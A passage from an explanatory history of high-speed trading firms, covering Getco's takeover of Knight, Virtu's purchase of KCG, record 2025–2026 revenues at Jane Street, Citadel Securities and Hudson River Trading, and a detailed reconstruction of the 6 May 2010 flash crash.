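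In November 2012 Getco offered to buy all of Knight for $3.50 a share, and the following month it won a bidding contest against Virtu, Finextra reported. DealBook valued the winning offer at about $1.4 billion.

The rescue of Knight may have been Getco's best trade of 2012. Getco's accounts for that year include $114 million of unrealised gains on securities it held as investments, seven times its net income. Most of that gain probably came from Knight, one of its main strategic holdings. Getco made it by having money available when a competitor urgently needed it, which did not require being faster than anyone else.

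Getco also wanted Knight's customers. In 2012 it still earned 94 percent of its revenue by trading with its own money, mostly on exchanges where it competed with other fast firms. Knight had a steady supply of orders from small investors, who are safer to trade with than large institutions because they seldom know anything that the market maker does not. Automated Trading Desk had also turned to small investors' orders a decade earlier, after its trading profits disappeared. The merger closed on 1 July 2013, and the combined company took the name KCG.

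### Virtu's one losing day

Virtu, the losing bidder, seemed to be having a much easier time. The company traces its history to the early 1980s, when its co-founder Vincent Viola bought a membership of the New York Mercantile Exchange and became a market maker in its trading pits (Virtu Financial, 2018). When Virtu first filed to sell shares to the public, in March 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of the previous 1,238 trading days (Themis Trading, *12 Facts From The Virtu S-1 That You May Have Missed*, 2014). By the end of 2014, it had lost money on one day in 1,485, according to Mamudi and Picker. Both counts are based on trading income before overheads.

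The exception was a data error. According to the Bloomberg article *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*, Virtu's model missed a special dividend, which cost the firm at least a million dollars.

A firm that makes millions of small trades can have very steady results even if its advantage on each trade is tiny. Virtu made about 5.3 million trades a day in 2014, and only 49 percent of them were profitable. Fortune (2015) reported that critics still took Virtu's record as evidence that fast traders had an unfair advantage.

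If trades are independent of one another, the average daily gain, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of their number:

daily gain / daily standard deviation = √(number of trades) × (gain per trade / standard deviation per trade)

If daily results follow a bell curve, a firm that loses money on one day in 1,485 has an average daily gain about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. If Virtu's 5.3 million daily trades were independent, it would have needed an average gain per trade of only about one seven-hundredth of the standard deviation of a single trade (3.2 divided by 2,300, the approximate square root of 5.3 million). In practice, a sudden market move can affect thousands of trades at once, so Virtu needed a larger average gain than this or very good hedging. It did hedge its positions, and it spread its trading across shares, currencies, commodities, options and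 bonds.

A profit of 3.2 standard deviations a day is equivalent to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 51. The median firm in the Swedish study had a ratio of 1.61, which excludes any hedges in futures.

In 2014, Virtu had revenue of $723 million, or about 54 cents a trade before costs, and net income of $190 million. Getco had earned more revenue and nearly as much profit in 2011, but its profit almost disappeared the next year, whereas Virtu increased both revenue and profit in 2014. Virtu's wider range of markets probably helped, since Getco still earned most of its revenue from American shares, where competition had reduced profits the most. But two firms in different years are weak evidence, and Virtu may simply have been better run.

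### Virtu buys what was left

The merger did not restore profits as Getco had hoped. KCG Holdings' *Consolidated Statements of Operations* show trading revenue of $271 million in the first half of 2017, down from $411 million a year earlier. At that rate, revenue for the full year would have been about $540 million, roughly a third of the $1.5 billion that Getco and Knight together took in from trading in 2011. The categories may not match exactly, and the first half of 2017 was a weak period, but neither explains so large a decline.

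KCG saved some money by sharing technology. It spent $78 million on communications and data in those six months, or $156 million at a yearly rate, while Getco and Knight together had spent about $182 million on similar items in 2012. But revenue fell much faster than this cost, which rose from 18 percent of trading revenue in early 2016 to 29 percent a year later.

In April 2017 Virtu agreed to buy KCG for $1.4 billion in cash, and it completed the purchase in July. That was about the price Getco had offered for Knight alone, although KCG had since sold Knight's reverse mortgage business. The purchase gave Virtu Knight's business with small investors, which it had tried to buy in 2012 before Getco outbid it. Virtu calculated that the prices it gave these investors in 2017 were better than the best public quotes by more than $300 million in total.

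## Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading: record revenues, 2020 to 2026

Jane Street, a private trading firm in New York, earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, more than JPMorgan Chase's $35.8 billion, according to *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by VCCircle. Two other private firms, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, earned a little over $12 billion each. When Virtu bought KCG in 2017, KCG's trading revenue was running at about $540 million a year. Jane Street made that much in about three and a half trading days in 2025.

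All three compete in the markets where Getco's profits disappeared, so they are the firms most likely to have turned speed into lasting dominance. They also earn money from slower strategies, and they do not publish how much comes from fast trading and how much from slow.

### Figures from lenders' documents and unnamed people

The best-sourced figure is Jane Street's 2023 trading revenue of $10.6 billion, about the same as in 2022. Bloomberg saw it in documents that the firm showed to investors in a debt sale, according to The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024). For 2025, Reuters also saw documents but relied partly on unnamed people. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) gives the same 2025 total as Reuters but cites only unnamed people.

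Unnamed people also supplied the figures for the other two firms. The Business Times' *Citadel Securities nets record US$12 billion trading haul* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives Citadel Securities' revenue for 2024 and 2025, and $20.5 billion for Jane Street in 2024. Hedgeweek's *Griffin's Citadel Securities reports record $9.7bn trading revenue* gives a 55 percent rise in 2024 and revenue of $7.5 billion for 2022. Because $9.7 billion is only 29 percent more than $7.5 billion, the 55 percent must be measured from 2023, when revenue would have been about $6.3 billion.

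| Trading revenue, billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | about 10.6 | 10.6 | 20.5 | 39.6 | over 40, to mid-August |
| Citadel Securities | 7.5 | about 6.3 | 9.7 | 12.2 | over 15, to September |
| Hudson River Trading | – | – | – | 12.3 | over 21, to September |

Each 2026 figure comes from a single unnamed source. Jane Street's is from *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, gives Citadel Securities' nine-month figure, including more than $3.4 billion in the third quarter. *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* (Davies, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report for Hudson River's total. It puts the growth at 74 percent, apparently comparing nine months of 2026 with all of 2025,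 which would make the total $21.4 billion.

Revenue varies much more from quarter to quarter than from year to year. In the first quarter of 2026, Hudson River took in $6.4 billion and Jane Street more than $16 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026). In the second quarter, Hudson River took in $11.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* (2026), and Citadel Securities took in $7.3 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026). Three quarters earlier, Hudson River had called $3.7 billion a record, Disruption Banking (2025) reported.

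| Trading revenue, billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | about 6.8 | 15.5 | over 16 | – | – |
| Citadel Securities | about 2.6 | 3.8 | about 4.3 | 7.3 | over 3.4 |
| Hudson River Trading | 3.7 | about 3.1 | 6.4 | 11.4 | about 3.6 |

The entries marked "about" are calculated from growth rates and totals for longer periods. If they are right, Hudson River's revenue fell by about two thirds between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly its level a year earlier.

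Jane Street's $3.8 billion lead over JPMorgan in 2025 depends partly on what each firm counts. Jane Street's figure includes gains on long-term investments. JPMorgan left a $4.6 billion gain on its stake in the card company Visa out of its markets revenue of $12.1 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Gains of $3.8 billion on Jane Street's private stakes would be enough to explain its 2025 lead.

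### What the money came from

All the firms benefited from volatility, but only when prices swung back and forth. A market maker that buys 1,000 shares at $99 as the price dips from $100 gains $1,000 if it can sell them when the price returns to $100, but loses $1,000 if the price falls to $98. Davies describes 2026 as a year of such swings, with investors who kept changing their minds about artificial intelligence (AI), and says overall trading volumes were not especially high.

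Banks also earned more. JPMorgan's trading revenue of $12.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 was 36 percent more than the $8.9 billion that Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul* gives for the same quarter of 2025. New York State's comptroller expected the brokerage businesses of New York Stock Exchange members to earn more than $90 billion in 2026, up from a record $65.1 billion, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street eyes record bonuses as profit heads past US$90 billion* (2026). The trading firms grew much faster. In the second quarter, Citadel Securities' revenue more than tripled from a year earlier and Hudson River's more than quadrupled.

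Jane Street's original speciality was exchange-traded funds, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Jane Street Group LLC Outlook Revised To Positive* (2024). A fund's shares should be worth the same as the securities it holds, and certain large dealers can exchange one for the other with the fund's manager. For SPY, every dealer sees the new value in the Chicago futures price at almost the same moment, and the fastest wins. For a corporate bond fund, a better estimate is worth more than a faster one, because many of the bonds may not have traded that day. The dealer has to estimate what they are worth and then find bonds to buy or sell against the fund.

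The firm has since spread into shares, options and bonds around the world. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and its value depends on how much the market is likely to move, which a dealer also has to estimate. (Jane Street's options trading in India led to a dispute with the regulator there.)

Citadel Securities' main business is filling small investors' orders, and it handles more than a third of their share trades in the United States, 星島日報 reported. Getco bought Knight to get into this steady and relatively safe business. Brokers send the orders directly to Citadel Securities, so it doesn't have to win a race at an exchange to fill them, but it still needs fast, accurate prices to avoid losing money.

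Jane Street also has a unit that works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks and months, and it owns stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. Reuters and Bloomberg both report that these stakes raised its 2025 results, but neither says by how much. A crude guess is possible for the last quarter of 2025, when Citadel Securities, whose figures exclude its sister hedge fund, earned 44 percent more than in the previous quarter. If Jane Street's trading had grown at the same rate, it would have earned about $9.8 billion, not $15.5 billion. The other $5.7 billion could be gains on private stakes, or Jane Street may have traded better than its rival.

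### How much of it depends on being fastest

The three firms together earned $64.1 billion in 2025. The London researchers estimated that races for stale quotes in shares were worth $6.5 billion worldwide in 2020, which is about a tenth of that. Their widest time window would raise the 2020 figure to about $11.4 billion. If the value of share trading had then doubled by 2025, the prize would be about $23 billion:

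$6.5 billion × (0.74 / 0.42) × 2 = about $23 billion

That is a little over a third of the three firms' revenue, and other firms would have won part of it. But the true fraction could be higher, because the London estimate covers only shares and leaves out the losses a market maker avoids by cancelling a quote in time. The calculation is good evidence that racing for shares did not bring in most of the money, but much weaker evidence about how much came from all the trades in which being slow would have cost money.

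The quarterly swings in revenue don't show how much of it came from speed. A firm's latency rank can't change enough in three months to cut its revenue by two thirds, so market conditions must have caused the fall. But volatile markets also create more stale quotes, so a firm that earned all its revenue from speed races would also have had a very good spring in 2026.

From 2024 to 2025, revenue rose by 25 percent at Citadel Securities and 93 percent at Jane Street, although both firms faced the same markets. Jane Street is unlikely to have become so much faster in one year. A likelier explanation is that it also earned money from positions held for longer and from stakes in private companies, while Citadel Securities kept its hedge fund business outside the firm.

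### Why holding longer takes capital

Hudson River came from high-frequency trading, but by late 2025 it was increasingly holding positions for days and even weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025). The arithmetic of forecasting explains much of the attraction. If price changes are random, their typical size grows with the square root of time. Take a share that typically moves 200 basis points (2 percent) in a trading day of 6.5 hours, and a forecast with a correlation of 0.05 with the price change that follows, which is a very weak forecast. The expected gain is the correlation multiplied by the typical move:

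one second: 0.05 × 1.3 = 0.07 basis points

one hour: 0.05 × 78 = 3.9 basis points

one day: 0.05 × 200 = 10 basis points

The average half-spread in the London study was about 3 basis points. A trader who pays it can't profit from the one-second forecast, makes a little on the one-hour forecast, and does well on the one-day forecast. Arriving ten microseconds late takes almost nothing away from a gain that builds up over a day. In practice, forecasts usually get weaker over longer horizons, so the advantage of holding longer is smaller than in this example.

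Longer holding needs far more money:

average position = value bought per hour × hours held

A firm that buys $1 billion of shares an hour and holds each for one second has about $280,000 tied up. Holding them for an hour ties up $1 billion, and holding them for a full trading day ties up $6.5 billion. Longer holding also adds risk. If all the shares rose and fell together, the $6.5 billion position would gain or lose $130 million on a typical day. A firm with little capital cannot make most of these longer trades, even if its forecasts are strong.

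Trading capital is therefore more likely than speed to be what sets the largest firms apart. Citadel Securities had $21.8 billion at the end of 2025, and Hudson River had about $20 billion in March 2026. Virtu had $3.4 billion in the autumn of 2026, after borrowing another $500 million, according to Benzinga's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

| Firm | Trading capital (billions of dollars) | Revenue, Q3 2026 (billions of dollars) | Revenue per dollar of capital |
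|---|---|---|---|
| Virtu | 3.4 | 0.70 | 21 cents |
| Hudson River Trading | about 20 | about 3.6 | 18 cents |
| Citadel Securities | 21.8 | over 3.4 | 16 cents |

Virtu earned slightly more on each dollar of capital than the two larger firms, which earned about five times as much with about six times the capital. The larger firms' ratios are probably a little too high, since their capital figures are months older than their revenue figures and both firms were very profitable in between. Virtu also defines its trading income in its own way. Even so, the differences in revenue closely follow the differences in capital. That alone doesn't show whether the capital or the revenue came first, because firms that earn more can also save more.

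### Computing power and people

The firms, which once bought special chips to react faster, now buy computing power to predict better. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* collects the firms' own claims about how many graphics processors they have, the chips used to train machine-learning models. XTX Markets, a London firm, claims more than 25,000, and Jane Street "tens of thousands". Jane Street has also reportedly signed contracts worth about $19 billion with CoreWeave and Crusoe, which rent out computing power. That is more than 60 times the reported cost of the Spread Networks cable.

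A newcomer to the Chicago race could afford a microwave network, even if it struggled to find a tower, but few could sign a $19 billion contract. Computing power is for sale to anyone, though, and a firm gains no lead over others that rent the same chips. Citadel Securities gets most of its computing power from Google. Hudson River has built a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain and also rents from four providers. The firms are again all buying the same equipment, now at a much higher price, and it is too early to tell whether the spending will raise their profits or only keep them level with one another.

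Trading firms don't need speed to make very large profits. Quadrature Capital in London uses machine learning to predict price movements over hours and days, and made $8.7 billion in trading gains in a year with 246 staff, according to Realtid's *Okänd hedgefond betalar mer skatt än HSBC och Barclays*, which cites the Financial Times. That is about $35 million per employee, compared with $11 million at Jane Street in 2025 and less than $7 million at Citadel Securities. Quadrature's founders returned outside investors' money in 2018 because they feared that a larger fund would earn lower returns. XTX earned £3.9 billion in 2025 with about 250 staff, according to 洪's *英國男Alex Gerko創辦XTX交易公司 去年獲分紅8.95億英鎊* (2026).

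Davies reports that quant funds, which are hedge funds that trade on mathematical models, had a miserable year in 2026 while the trading firms thrived. Both kinds of firm hire the same sort of mathematicians and physicists, so forecasting skill alone is unlikely to explain such a sharp split. Market makers also have a constant flow of other people's orders, and they profit from the swings that made prices hard to forecast.

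The firms need people as well as machines to win those orders. Citadel Securities spent $3.5 billion on pay in the first 11 months of 2025, up from about $3 billion in all of 2024, and has hired heavily from banks such as Goldman Sachs. It now employs traders to handle large orders by hand for pension funds and other institutions, and has about 400 of its more than 1,800 staff in Asia, according to The Business Times' *Citadel Securities plots Asia push with hiring, office expansion*. Hudson River employees telephone customers to win more orders from retail brokers and more bond business. Jane Street had 2,631 employees at the end of 2023 and about 3,500 in 2026. It accounted for 10.4 percent of share trading in North America in 2023. A firm that trades in many places can more often match a seller in one with a buyer in another, so it needs to hold less stock.

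### July 2026

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade. That is more than 30 times what Knight lost in 45 minutes, and nearly as much as Jane Street had earned in the first quarter.

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner that bet on AI companies, lost heavily that month and received margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash or securities when investments bought with borrowed money fall in value. To raise money, it sold a large part of its stock holdings to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund and the sister company of Citadel Securities. Jane Street had invested in Situational Awareness and also owned stakes in AI companies directly.

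Reports differ on how much of the loss came from the fund. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, reported for Reuters that the whole $15 billion came from exposure to the fund, citing two people. Doherty and colleagues, citing one person, reported that the investment and wrong bets on Asian shares caused part of the losses, amid a wider fall in share prices. The second account is easier to believe. Jane Street said that the fall left its stake in the fund flat for the year, so the stake had gained about as much since January as it lost in July. If the stake alone lost $15 billion, it must have gained about that much in six months. Its gains probably also counted toward the record revenues of the first half of the year.

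The fund survived, according to Doherty and colleagues, although The DESK's *Jane Street launches giant bond issuance* (2026) describes it as having gone under.

Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, told staff in a note that the firm had closed a significant part of its losing positions and reduced risk elsewhere. He wrote that it had kept improving its strategies with short time horizons and that "trading seems more profitable than ever". He gave no figures, and the note became public while Jane Street was marketing bonds to investors, when good news would help the sale. A short time horizon could also mean seconds or minutes, over which forecasts and customers' orders matter as much as microsecond speed.

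The revenue total gives him some support. Jane Street had earned more than $40 billion by mid-August. If that is after the July loss, as a net figure should be, the firm earned about $39 billion from April to mid-August before the loss:

40 + 15 − 16 = $39 billion

No earlier period of that length comes close. But rising AI investments would have produced part of it, and Batty's statement is the only direct evidence on the short-horizon part. Rival firms' results are consistent with his statement. Citadel Securities' revenue in the quarter that included July was 29 percent higher than a year earlier, and Hudson River did not expect losses like Jane Street's.

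In the weeks around the disclosure, Jane Street sold $14.6 billion of bonds to investors including Fidelity and the bond manager Pimco. Knight's shareholders had lost most of their company in its rescue, but Jane Street had far more capital and a long record of profit, so it could borrow nearly as much as it had lost without its owners giving up their stakes. Lenders still charge Jane Street for the risk. S&P rated the new bonds BB, which is below investment grade, and in July Moody's lowered its outlook for the firm from positive to stable. Moody's rates the smaller Citadel Securities as investment grade.

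### Did speed pay for the rest?

Of the three firms, Hudson River offers the strongest evidence that early high-frequency trading profits helped fund later growth. It began as a high-frequency trading firm in 2002 and added slower strategies only years later, so those profits very likely paid for at least some of its capital and researchers. It also borrowed, and in 2026 it was seeking another $600 million to increase its trading capacity.

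Jane Street's credit reports show the same mix of retained profits and borrowing, but with less connection to speed, because the trading profits that built the firm came mainly from pricing exchange-traded funds. The firm took a $2 billion loan in 2019, of which $500 million was new money, and expected to use it to expand its trading capital, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Jane Street Group LLC Senior Secured Term Loan Rated 'BB-'* (2019). By 2022 its capital had improved, mainly because of its high earnings, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Jane Street Group LLC Outlook Revised To Positive* (2022). It had $21.3 billion in equity by early 2024. It then borrowed $5.4 billion in a little over a year, while its risks grew faster than its equity, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Jane Street Group LLC 'BB' Ratings Affirmed Following New Notes Issuance* (2025).

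Citadel Securities falls somewhere in between. It needs speed to offer small investors good prices, but its strength in that business comes from its relationships with brokers. Griffin was also already running a successful hedge fund when he founded the firm.

Getco was among the fastest firms in 2009, but within four years it had lost most of its share of American trading, and it is not in the tables above. Early speed was therefore not enough for dominance. A firm probably still has to be fast to make markets on exchanges, because slower firms lose more on stale quotes, and this keeps some competitors out. Among firms that are fast enough, capital, customers and good forecasts seem to decide who grows.

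The modest claim does not specify how much speed a firm needs. Hudson River's decision to hold positions for longer suggests that its managers expected to gain more from that than from another round of faster chips. Batty's note suggests that Jane Street has not given up on short-horizon trading. After July the firm had good reason to prefer it, because a trader who holds shares for a few seconds can be wrong about the AI industry without losing much money.

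## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a very large order to sell S&P 500 futures reached a market that many buyers had already left. Even traders who hold positions for only a few seconds need someone to sell to. American share indexes dropped by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what became known as the flash crash. Regulators later examined the records of every account that traded the future that day. Those records are good evidence of how high-speed firms behaved when the market broke down, but weaker evidence of whether they profited.

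### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of the report's summary.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2:00 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 161 points, or about 1.5 percent, according to Senate testimony by the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro (2010). By 2:30 it was down about 2.5 percent, and standing orders to buy the main S&P 500 future had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

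| New York time, p.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The future falls about 3 percent, and fast firms sell about 2,000 contracts |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading in the future for five seconds |
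| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the future soon starts to rise |
| After 2:45 | Some single shares trade at a penny or less, and others at $100,000 |
| About 2:51 | The mutual fund company finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |
| 3:08 | The future is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The joint report did not name the seller, but the press widely blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as large but unremarkable for a firm that had made similar trades for decades.

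The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time it took. On the three days before, about 99 contracts changed hands each second. At that pace the sale would have lasted more than two hours:

99 × 60 × 0.09 = about 530 contracts a minute

75,000 / 530 = about 140 minutes

On 6 May trading was much heavier, and the program finished in about 20 minutes. Some months earlier, the same company had made a sale of similar size using manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

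The program in effect treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from fast firms trading with one another. In the early minutes, these firms bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the mutual fund company for the remaining buyers. Then, in about 15 seconds, they traded 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The joint report calls this a "hot potato" effect. Those 27,000 contracts alone added about 2,400 to what the program would try to sell over the next minute. By 2:45:28, the whole order book held standing bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts.

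### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's matching engine stops if the next trade would move the price of this future by more than 6 index points. On 6 May the next trade would have moved it by 6.5 points, so trading paused for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

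CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the bids that led to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, and one event cannot show whether bargain hunters would have arrived anyway. But the timing supports its account. The price rose throughout the next six minutes even as the mutual fund company sold its remaining 40,000 contracts, more than it had sold during the fall, so buyers must have returned.

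### Shares at a penny

Trading in individual shares got worse while the futures recovered. Many firms that supplied quotes had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 many of them stopped. In a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, said firms had explained in interviews that they had hit limits on their positions and losses and could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data were right.

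Some also feared that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, which could undo a firm's purchase of shares but leave its sale of them in place.

Many of the firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent the orders to the exchanges instead. Some were stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell once a share falls to a chosen price. When these orders arrived, often the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholder bids at prices such as a penny. Market makers posted these because a rule required them always to quote both a price to buy and a price to sell.

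Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. But over 98 percent of the shares that changed hands traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Even a company as large as Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, was down 23 percent in one minute and 36 percent in the next. Berman found it telling that nobody in the market would spend $25 million to buy the shares at a 23 percent discount.

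### How the fast firms traded that day

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) uses the CFTC's records of every trade in the futures contract from 3 to 6 May. It identifies accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a position, classifies the 16 that traded most often as high-frequency traders, and calls the other 190 or so market makers. It sorts the accounts by their behaviour on the first three days only, so an account that behaved differently in the crash stays in its group.

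| Trading in the S&P 500 future | 3–5 May, daily average | 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts traded, all accounts | 2.4 million | 5.1 million |
| High-frequency traders' share | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers' share | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Part of high-frequency traders' volume that hit standing orders | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Part of market makers' volume that hit standing orders | 35.0% | 32.5% |

High-frequency traders stayed in the market on 6 May, trading about 1.46 million contracts, compared with a daily average of about 820,000 before the crash. Their share of trading fell because total trading more than doubled.

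The high-frequency firms never held more than about 4,000 futures contracts, worth some $200 million, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the high-frequency firms could absorb within their usual limits. Most of the extra contracts went to other traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling shares to offset them.

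The economists also tested whether the second-by-second link between the fast firms' holdings and the price changed during the fall. They found a reliable change for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. The 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues estimates that, other things being equal, high-frequency traders took about 140 seconds to get rid of half of their position both before and on 6 May, while market makers' time fell from about 175 seconds to about 90.

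The records also show signs of sniping. On the three normal days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34 percent of the buying that hit standing offers. Their share was 58 percent in the last 100 contracts before the offer price rose and only 15 percent in the first 100 afterwards. The pattern was much the same on 6 May.

A trading pattern that does not change can still do damage when bids disappear. Selling 2,000 contracts over three minutes matters little when there are bids for 100,000, as there were that morning, but Berman put total bids at about 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in drafts from 2011 and 2014 that the fast firms had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version has a narrower main conclusion, that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The three versions are compatible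 but differ in emphasis, and outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, according to the 2014 draft, the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results came out.

In shares, the fast firms did pull back, but only after the main fall. Berman reported that 17 of them accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the money traded on 6 May, which was about normal. In the 15 minutes before 2:45, they went from balanced trading to selling more aggressively than they bought, much as the whole market did. After 2:45, their activity fell considerably. The records did not support either the theory that fast firms had forced prices down by flooding exchanges with messages or the claim that they had steadied the market.

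### Rival explanations

The size of the order cannot be the whole explanation. In the previous 12 months there had been two other single-day sales at least as large, one of them by the same company, and neither caused a crash. Also, more than half of the contracts in the May sale traded after the price had started to recover. Berman argued that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, and that this took a few minutes.

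The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program only posted offers for others to accept and never traded against standing bids, which would make it much harder to blame for the crash. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the finance professors Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the program's trades and found that about half of its orders were posted offers and half traded against standing bids.

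Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) explains the crash through the link between the future and SPY. Normally, when somebody sells a lot of futures, arbitrage firms buy them and sell SPY, so the seller indirectly reaches the buyers of SPY as well. If the arbitrage stops, the seller has only the buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that the link broke down, and show that this can be extremely costly for a large seller. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, in INSEAD Knowledge, compares the break to the mild first wave of an earthquake, which arrives before the damaging one.

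This could explain why an order that the market would normally have absorbed moved the price so far. It is harder to reconcile with arbitrage firms' statements to the regulators that they were buying futures and selling SPY in the minutes before the low. SPY also fell by more than 6 percent over the same four and a half minutes in which the future fell by more than 5 percent, so the two markets were still moving together from one minute to the next. A break lasting seconds would fit both accounts. The SEC could have missed it because it reconstructed the share market mostly minute by minute.

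Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that shares and funds whose trading was split among more venues tended to have more extreme price moves in the crash. A thin order book on one exchange is more likely to run out of bids, even if other exchanges still have them. This helps explain the penny trades but not the fall in the futures, which trade in only one place.

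The most famous explanation is that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, helped cause the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders. They alleged that on 6 May his program kept roughly $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the futures book, constantly moving them so they would not trade, and that he made about $879,000 that day. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not settle whether his orders had contributed to the crash.

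Orders of that size come to around 3,600 contracts, about a twentieth of the mutual fund company's sale. They may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, when bids were already disappearing. But by the prosecutors' account, Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. beSpacific's *The Flash Crash* reproduces the abstract of a study that examined the entire order book, including orders that never traded, at one-millisecond intervals. The government alleged that Sarao had caused the crash, but the researchers thought this "highly unlikely".

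The sale was probably necessary for the crash but not sufficient. Market makers keep only enough capital on hand for ordinary days, because holding enough for rare ones costs money, so a sudden excess of sellers can cause a crash even without news. On 6 May the bids had been thinning for hours, and the selling program did not adjust. A crash can happen this way without a crime or unusual behaviour by fast firms.

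### Who gained

The best evidence on the fast firms' profits is in the 2011 draft. The economists valued each account's position after every trade:

profit = sum over all trades of (contracts held before the trade × change in price since the previous trade)

The high-frequency traders made money on all four days and appeared "even more successful" on 6 May than before. The market makers, who were slower to sell what they had bought, appeared to lose significant amounts during the crash. The main text of the published version leaves this result out.

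The trading volume gives a sense of scale. The smallest price step in the future is worth $12.50 a contract. If the 16 accounts had earned a whole step on every contract they traded that day, which is much more than fast firms usually keep, they would have made:

1.46 million × $12.50 = about $18 million

That is far more than the about $1 million a day that fast firms made from this future over the next two years, but it is hardly the basis for a lasting advantage.

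The mutual fund company probably lost far more than the fast firms gained. When its program started, the future traded at 1,127.75, so 75,000 contracts were worth about $4.23 billion. If it received the reported $4.1 billion, the fall cost it about $130 million. Rounding the sale to the nearest $100 million could move that estimate by $50 million either way.

Some buyers profited, though nobody has published their names. Berman's figures imply that Procter & Gamble traded at about $42 at its low, and the stock rose more than 25 percent in the next five minutes. About 500,000 shares traded in the minute of the low. If they had all traded at the lowest price, the buyers would have made about $5 million. The buyers could keep their gains because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price.

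The exchanges cancelled the trades with the steepest price falls. Preliminary slides by the SEC (2010) appear to list about 14,500 trades at falls of more than 60 percent, in which buyers paid $8.3 million in total. Small investors whose stop-loss orders had sold at prices down by a third or a half probably suffered the largest permanent losses, because the exchanges let those trades stand.

No firm gained lasting power from any of this. Getco's trading revenue barely rose in 2011 and fell steeply in 2012. The crash may even have hurt the whole industry, because it turned public opinion against high-frequency trading. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80 percent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as a main cause of that day's volatility.

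### Pauses and price bands

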